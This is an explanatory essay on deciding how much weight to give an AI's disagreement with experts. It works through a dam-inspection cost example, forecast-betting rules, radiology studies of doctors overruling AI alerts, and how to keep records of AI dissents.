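Suppose a power company's engineers estimate a 5% chance that a dam's spillway, the channel that carries floodwater past the dam, will fail this spring. An AI that has studied the inspection records estimates 60%. Based on its record in past disputes with engineers, the AI's estimate gets a weight of one third, the same weight that Bridgewater's forecasting system earned against market prices. The company's estimate should then be one third of 60% plus two thirds of 5%, or about 23%.

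If the spillway fails, the flood will do $100 million of damage to farmland. The company can prevent this by lowering the reservoir now, at a cost of $40 million in lost electricity. It can also pay $5 million for an inspection that will settle the question. The expected costs are:

- carry on as planned: 23% of $100 million, or about $23 million
- lower the reservoir: $40 million
- inspect, and lower the reservoir only if the spillway is faulty: $5 million plus 23% of $40 million, or about $14 million

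The company should inspect, even though the spillway will probably hold. If it had listened only to its engineers, it would have carried on, because the expected cost would have been $5 million, compared with $7 million for inspecting.

More generally, let H be the harm, S the cost of switching plans and c the cost of an inquiry that settles the matter. Inquiring is better than carrying on if the chance of harm is above c/(H − S), and better than switching immediately if the chance is below 1 − c/S. For the company, those limits are 8.3% and 87.5%. Giving the AI a weight of just over 6% would raise the company's estimate above the lower limit, so the company doesn't need to know exactly how far to trust the AI, but it does need evidence that the AI deserves some weight. The models in ForecastGym deserved almost none against market prices.

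Other numbers favor other choices. The costs in this table are in millions of dollars.

| What changes | Carry on | Switch plans | Inquire first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 | 40 | 14 | Inquire |
| The AI deserves no weight | 5 | 40 | 7 | Carry on |
| Inquiry costs 20 | 23 | 40 | 29 | Carry on |
| Switching costs 5 | 23 | 5 | 6 | Switch |
| Harm is 300 and inquiry costs 35 | 70 | 40 | 44 | Switch |

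These calculations weight every dollar equally. If a $100 million loss would bankrupt the company, or if people lived below the dam, the harm should count for more, and a smaller chance of failure would justify an inspection.

### When the check is slow or unreliable

Real inspections are sometimes wrong. If this one is right 90% of the time, whether or not the spillway is sound, the expected cost of inspecting and following the result rises from $14 million to about $19 million. If it is right only 80% of the time, the expected cost is about $23 million, so the company might as well carry on.

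An inspection can also finish too late. Suppose it takes a month, and a faulty spillway has a 50% chance of failing during that month. Inspecting first would then cost about $21 million on average. The company could rent flood barriers for $3 million a month, which would halve the damage. Renting them only during the inspection would lower the average cost to $18.5 million. The barriers are a hedge because they limit the damage if the AI is right, without requiring the company to decide yet whether it is.

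If no barriers are available and a faulty spillway has a 70% chance of failing before the inspection ends, inspecting first has a slightly higher expected cost than carrying on. But suppose the company can lower the reservoir immediately, inspect the spillway, and refill the reservoir if the spillway is sound, recovering $30 million of the $40 million. The expected cost is then $22 million, lower than for either of the other options. When a step is easy to reverse, it can make sense to act first and investigate afterward.

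### How much to commit

The company either inspects the spillway or doesn't, but many responses can be any size. A bank can spend ten hours or a thousand on an AI's warning about its loans. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* addresses a similar problem, which is how much to bet when a forecast differs from a market price. For a yes/no question, its rule based on the Brier score is to buy this number of contracts, each paying $1 if the event happens:

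2(p − q)

Here p is the forecast and q is the price. If the price is 5 cents, the forecaster buys 1.1 contracts when the forecast is 60% and only 0.1 when it is 10%. A negative number means betting against the event. Only the relative sizes of the bets matter, so a forecaster with more money can multiply every bet by a thousand.

An invented example shows why the bets should differ in size. An AI disagrees with ten market prices of 50 cents each. It gives one event a 90% chance, and the event happens. It gives the other nine a 55% chance, and three of them happen. The AI's Brier score is slightly better than the market's, but someone who bought one contract on each event would lose $1. Someone following the rule would buy 0.8 of a contract on the first event and 0.1 on each of the others, and would make 25 cents.

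With bets of this size, and ignoring trading costs, the average profit equals the market's Brier score minus the AI's, plus the average squared gap between their forecasts. The formula for the best weight in the section on AI's record then simplifies to half the average profit divided by the average squared gap, so an AI deserves some weight in a blend with the market price if these bets would have made money. Bridgewater's system was less accurate than the market, but by the profit formula, the bets would have made about 3 cents per question.

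A better-known method, the *Kelly criterion*, chooses the bets that would make the bettor's wealth grow fastest if the forecast were exactly right. It can lose money even when the forecast is more accurate than the price, as in this example from the paper:

| Outcome | Forecast | Price | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 80 cents | 10% |
| B | 32% | 10 cents | 10% |
| C | 4% | 10 cents | 80% |

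The forecast and the prices are both far off, but the forecast has the better expected Brier score. A Kelly bettor with $1 spends 64 cents on A, 32 cents on B and 4 cents on C, and gets back 72 cents on average. The 2(p − q) rule makes an average profit of 14 cents. The forecaster was right that A was overpriced but wrong to think the same of C. Kelly bets depend on ratios, so the difference between 4% and 10% counts as a big disagreement. Under the 2(p − q) rule, it counts as only six points, and the bet on the 16-point disagreement about A is much larger.

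The paper proves that its rule makes money on average under two conditions. The forecast must have a better expected score than the price, and the squared gap between forecast and price must be at least as large as what the bettor loses by pushing up the price while buying. Nobody can verify the first condition for a single event. The theorem doesn't guarantee the largest possible profit, and fees and the gap between buying and selling prices can use up a small advantage. The paper cites a leaderboard that turned AI forecasts into trades. Every AI on it lost money, although several had better scores than the market.

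An AI that is less accurate than the experts fails the first condition, but a blend of its forecast and theirs may meet it. The company should therefore base the size of its response on its own 23% estimate, which is 18 points above the engineers' figure, not on the AI's 60%. If a safety team has 100 hours for three equally important disputes, and its own estimates differ from the experts' by 5, 15 and 30 points, it could spend 10, 30 and 60 hours respectively. This is only a rough guide because the theorem is about bets. The team should also calculate a separate weight for very large disagreements, because an AI that strongly disputes a near-certainty is usually wrong.

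### What radiologists did when a clot detector disagreed

Hospitals rarely have time to calculate expected costs for every alert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how radiologists at an American hospital system used an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Its data include about 63,000 scans taken after the AI was introduced. When the AI detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays an orange alert with the suspicious area highlighted, but the radiologist makes the diagnosis.

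Radiologists agreed with the AI 84% of the time when it detected a clot and 97% of the time when it didn't. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily. That may be true, but the two kinds of dispute were almost equally common, with the AI alone finding a clot in 1.7% of scans and the radiologist alone finding one in 1.6%. The AI detected a clot in only about one scan in ten, so a similar number of disputes makes up a much larger share of its positive results.

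Radiologists rejected nearly 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and about 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was reliable or may have stopped checking it as carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that hospitals may also encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. The researchers can't separate these explanations with their data. The share of scans in which radiologists diagnosed a clot hardly changed after the AI arrived, and neither did patients' death rates.

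The outcome of a dispute with the AI also depended partly on which radiologist was on duty. Five years after the AI arrived, the typical radiologist rejected almost none of its positive results, while the most skeptical 5% rejected about half or more.

The software recorded how often each radiologist moved the cursor over the AI's highlighted image. Radiologists who did this for about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of the AI's positive results, while the groups who did it least and most often each agreed with 81%. The group who did it least may have been ignoring the AI, and the group who did it most may have been checking it closely, so a hospital can't tell from the disagreement rate alone whether its radiologists are taking the AI seriously.

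The study has little evidence about whether the AI or the radiologist was right. Doctors ordered another scan within 30 days after only 7% of disputes, compared with 4% of agreements. The published percentages imply that 26 patients had another scan after a radiologist rejected the AI's positive result. In 8 of them, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot the second time, and in 17 neither did. But clots can form or dissolve between scans. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one on the second in only 36% of patients. Doctors also choose whom to scan again, so these 26 patients may differ from the rest.

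### Why seeing the AI's answer may not help

Even doctors who pay attention to an AI may not use its advice well. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates toward the AI's but didn't improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4%, so the radiologists could use information the AI lacked.

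The AI's predictions helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a patient didn't have a condition, and hurt when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight and treating it as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

The second mistake leads to double-counting. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a faint shadow on the X-ray multiplies the odds by four. A radiologist who sees the shadow should put the chance of disease at 31%. If the AI's warning is based only on the same shadow, it adds no information. A radiologist who treats the warning as separate evidence multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 64%.

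The experiment can't show how radiologists treat an AI that correctly contradicts expert consensus. Agarwal and colleagues judged every answer against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, so they would have counted a correct dissent from those five as a mistake. The AI was also an older image classifier, and the participants had little time to learn its strengths.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone, unless radiologists can learn to combine the two kinds of evidence correctly. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a similar proposal by Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, who also worked on the experiment. They think current evidence favors neither full automation nor having AI assist with everything.

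Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how to divide decisions between people and an AI in a simpler task. They asked ordinary people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from GPT-4o. When GPT-4o was confident, people would have done better by following it. When it put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, people were right 62% of the time. The best policy was to let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and leave the rest to people. In a second experiment, decisions under this policy were right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when people saw the AI's probability and made every decision themselves.

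People were also too sure of themselves, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Overconfidence was the main reason they didn't follow the AI enough, whereas the radiologists mainly discounted the AI. A hospital may therefore need to show its radiologists evidence of the AI's accuracy, while a website may need to show its volunteers their own mistakes.

The best division of labor changes as models improve. With GPT-5.6 Sol and web search, the researchers estimate that people should decide 13.9% of cases, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. People's help would raise accuracy by 0.4 percentage points over full automation, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o. If people made every decision with Sol's help, accuracy would be 3.4 points lower than if Sol worked alone. These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's.

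The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's disagreements with the database's official answers and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them. But the people in these experiments weren't experts, and the researchers had adjusted the AI's probabilities to match how often statements were true. The results are therefore a weak reason to let a confident AI overrule specialists in a field where nobody has tested its confidence.

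### Defer, overrule or ask someone else

Many organizations will want a standing rule for disputes. The disagreement formula allows a rough comparison of the three rules that Pozzi and colleagues discuss. This comparison applies the earlier example, in which an AI is right in 450 of its 1,400 disputes, to a physician reading scans. It assumes that a second physician rejects 95% of the AI's mistaken objections and accepts half of its correct ones.

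| Rule | Mistakes in the 1,400 disputes | Extra readings |
|---|---|---|
| Defer to the AI | 950 | None |
| Let the first physician overrule it | 450, if the physician always does | None |
| Ask a second physician | About 270 | 1,400 |

The second physician needs to make different mistakes from the first to be useful. If both trained in the same way and the second accepts only one in ten of the AI's correct objections, there will be about 450 mistakes, and the hospital will have paid for 1,400 readings without any benefit. None of the rules catches the 50 scans in this example on which the physician and the AI are both wrong. Pozzi and colleagues cite research on this problem, where it is called "false confirmation" because the AI's agreement makes a mistaken doctor more confident.

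The best argument for deferring is that it is fast and a more accurate AI will help more patients. Pozzi and colleagues reply that many claims about AI outperforming doctors are exaggerated, and that an AI may not know what the patient has told the doctor. A doctor who defers may also be unable to explain the decision to the patient. The lack of an explanation matters less if the AI has proved much more reliable, since most patients would probably accept a poorer explanation for a better chance of recovery.

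Letting the physician overrule the AI makes clear who is responsible, and many official rules protect this power. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. The American Medical Association and the World Health Organization also want clinicians to be able to override AI. Pozzi and colleagues object that such rules don't specify when a doctor should use this power. But doctors who have it don't need to use it every time they disagree with the AI, so a hospital can also advise them on when the AI is usually right.

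The philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel propose that a physician should get a second opinion whenever a diagnostic AI disagrees. Two physicians can explain their reasons to each other and share responsibility. Pozzi and colleagues point out that this takes time, which a patient with a dangerous clot may not have, and that the second physician may suggest yet another treatment. Their objection is strongest in emergencies. But when a second reading takes a few minutes and a mistake could be fatal, the dam calculation favors getting one even if the AI is usually wrong.

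Doctors also have options between these three. They can repeat a test, collect more evidence or choose a treatment that suits both possibilities. For the 75-year-old with a small clot, Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Dr. Parker might prescribe a short course of blood thinners instead of a full course or none. Such a compromise is sensible if it reduces the expected harm, but not if partial treatment carries most of the risk of full treatment and little of the benefit.

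A hospital could therefore set a different default for each kind of dispute. It might follow the AI on routine measurements where the AI has a better record, ask a second reader about possible tumors, and let the physician decide in emergencies. Staff could override the default but would have to write down why.

### Who answers for ignoring a correct warning

A physician who has the final say is the obvious person to blame when a patient is harmed, so physicians who fear being sued may agree with the AI even when they have good reason not to. If a radiologist rejects a correct alert, it stays on file as evidence against them, whereas a radiologist who accepts a false alert can point to the AI, even though the patient may have an unnecessary scan or treatment.

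Pozzi and colleagues say that researchers have largely neglected the harm done when people wrongly overrule a correct AI. Their example comes from outside medicine. In 2015, staff overruled a computerized safety system on the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, and five people were seriously injured.

It seems fairest to judge people by what they knew and how they decided. A manager who refuses to pay for the $5 million inspection, despite a 23% chance of a $100 million loss, has made a bad decision even if the dam holds. If the manager pays for a competent inspection and it finds the spillway sound, keeping the reservoir full is a good decision, even if the spillway later fails. This standard could let people escape blame by following a procedure, so they should also have to show that they considered the AI's evidence.

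The organization should answer for conditions that an individual can't control. If a hospital sends each radiologist hundreds of alerts a day and leaves no time to read them, the hospital bears most of the responsibility for a missed warning. A developer that exaggerates its system's accuracy should share the blame when doctors trust it too much.

Pozzi and Jongsma, in *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, imagine a 68-year-old whose doctor suspects a stomach or bowel problem while an AI warns of a heart problem and recommends immediate admission. They ask whether the doctor should tell the patient about the disagreement. Here the doctor probably should, because the patient would bear the risk of going home and might prefer to stay for tests. Telling patients about every minor disagreement would worry them without giving them a useful choice.

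### What a record of dissents should contain

To learn which warnings deserve a response, a principal needs more than a list of the AI's successes. Each entry should contain:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The claim, its field, a deadline and a test that would settle it | The AI can't reinterpret a failed prediction later |
| The experts' probability and where it came from | Ten experts who rely on one study count as little more than one |
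| The AI's probability before and after it learns the experts' view | The principal can see whether it gave in |
| The AI's version, tools and evidence | The principal can judge whether the record applies to a newer model |
| Whether the dispute is about facts, the importance of the evidence or values | Only some disputes have a correct answer |
| What people did, why, and what it cost | The principal can find out whether the response was worthwhile |
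| The outcome, and whether the response affected it | A prevented disaster doesn't count as a false alarm |

The principal can then calculate a separate weight for each field. With only a few cases, luck can produce a misleading figure, so the principal should combine each field's weight with the AI's overall record. Suppose the AI's overall weight is 0.33, but ten resolved dam disputes suggest 0.8. If the principal counts the overall record as 40 dam disputes, the new weight is (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.33)/50, or 0.42. As more dam disputes are resolved, the overall record will matter less.

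Missing outcomes are a bigger problem, because people mostly investigate the warnings they already believe. Suppose an AI gives 300 warnings. Staff accept 100 and find that 40 are right, then dismiss the other 200 without checking. Counting only the accepted warnings gives a success rate of 40%, while treating every dismissed warning as wrong gives 13%. If staff check 20 of the dismissed warnings at random and find that three are right, they can estimate that about 30 of the 200 were right, which makes the overall success rate about 23%. This estimate is uncertain with only 20 checks, but it is more credible than the other two.

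Staff should also check a random sample of cases in which the AI agreed with the experts. This is the only way to find mistakes that the AI and the experts share, and it lets the principal estimate c in the disagreement formula.

Overseers should record disputes about values but leave them out of the accuracy figures. Dr. Parker and the AI may agree on what the scan shows and on the risks of each treatment, but Dr. Parker may worry more about bleeding while the AI's recommendation puts more weight on preventing another clot. The patient's outcome can't show which risk mattered more, so the doctor should ask the patient which one matters more to them.
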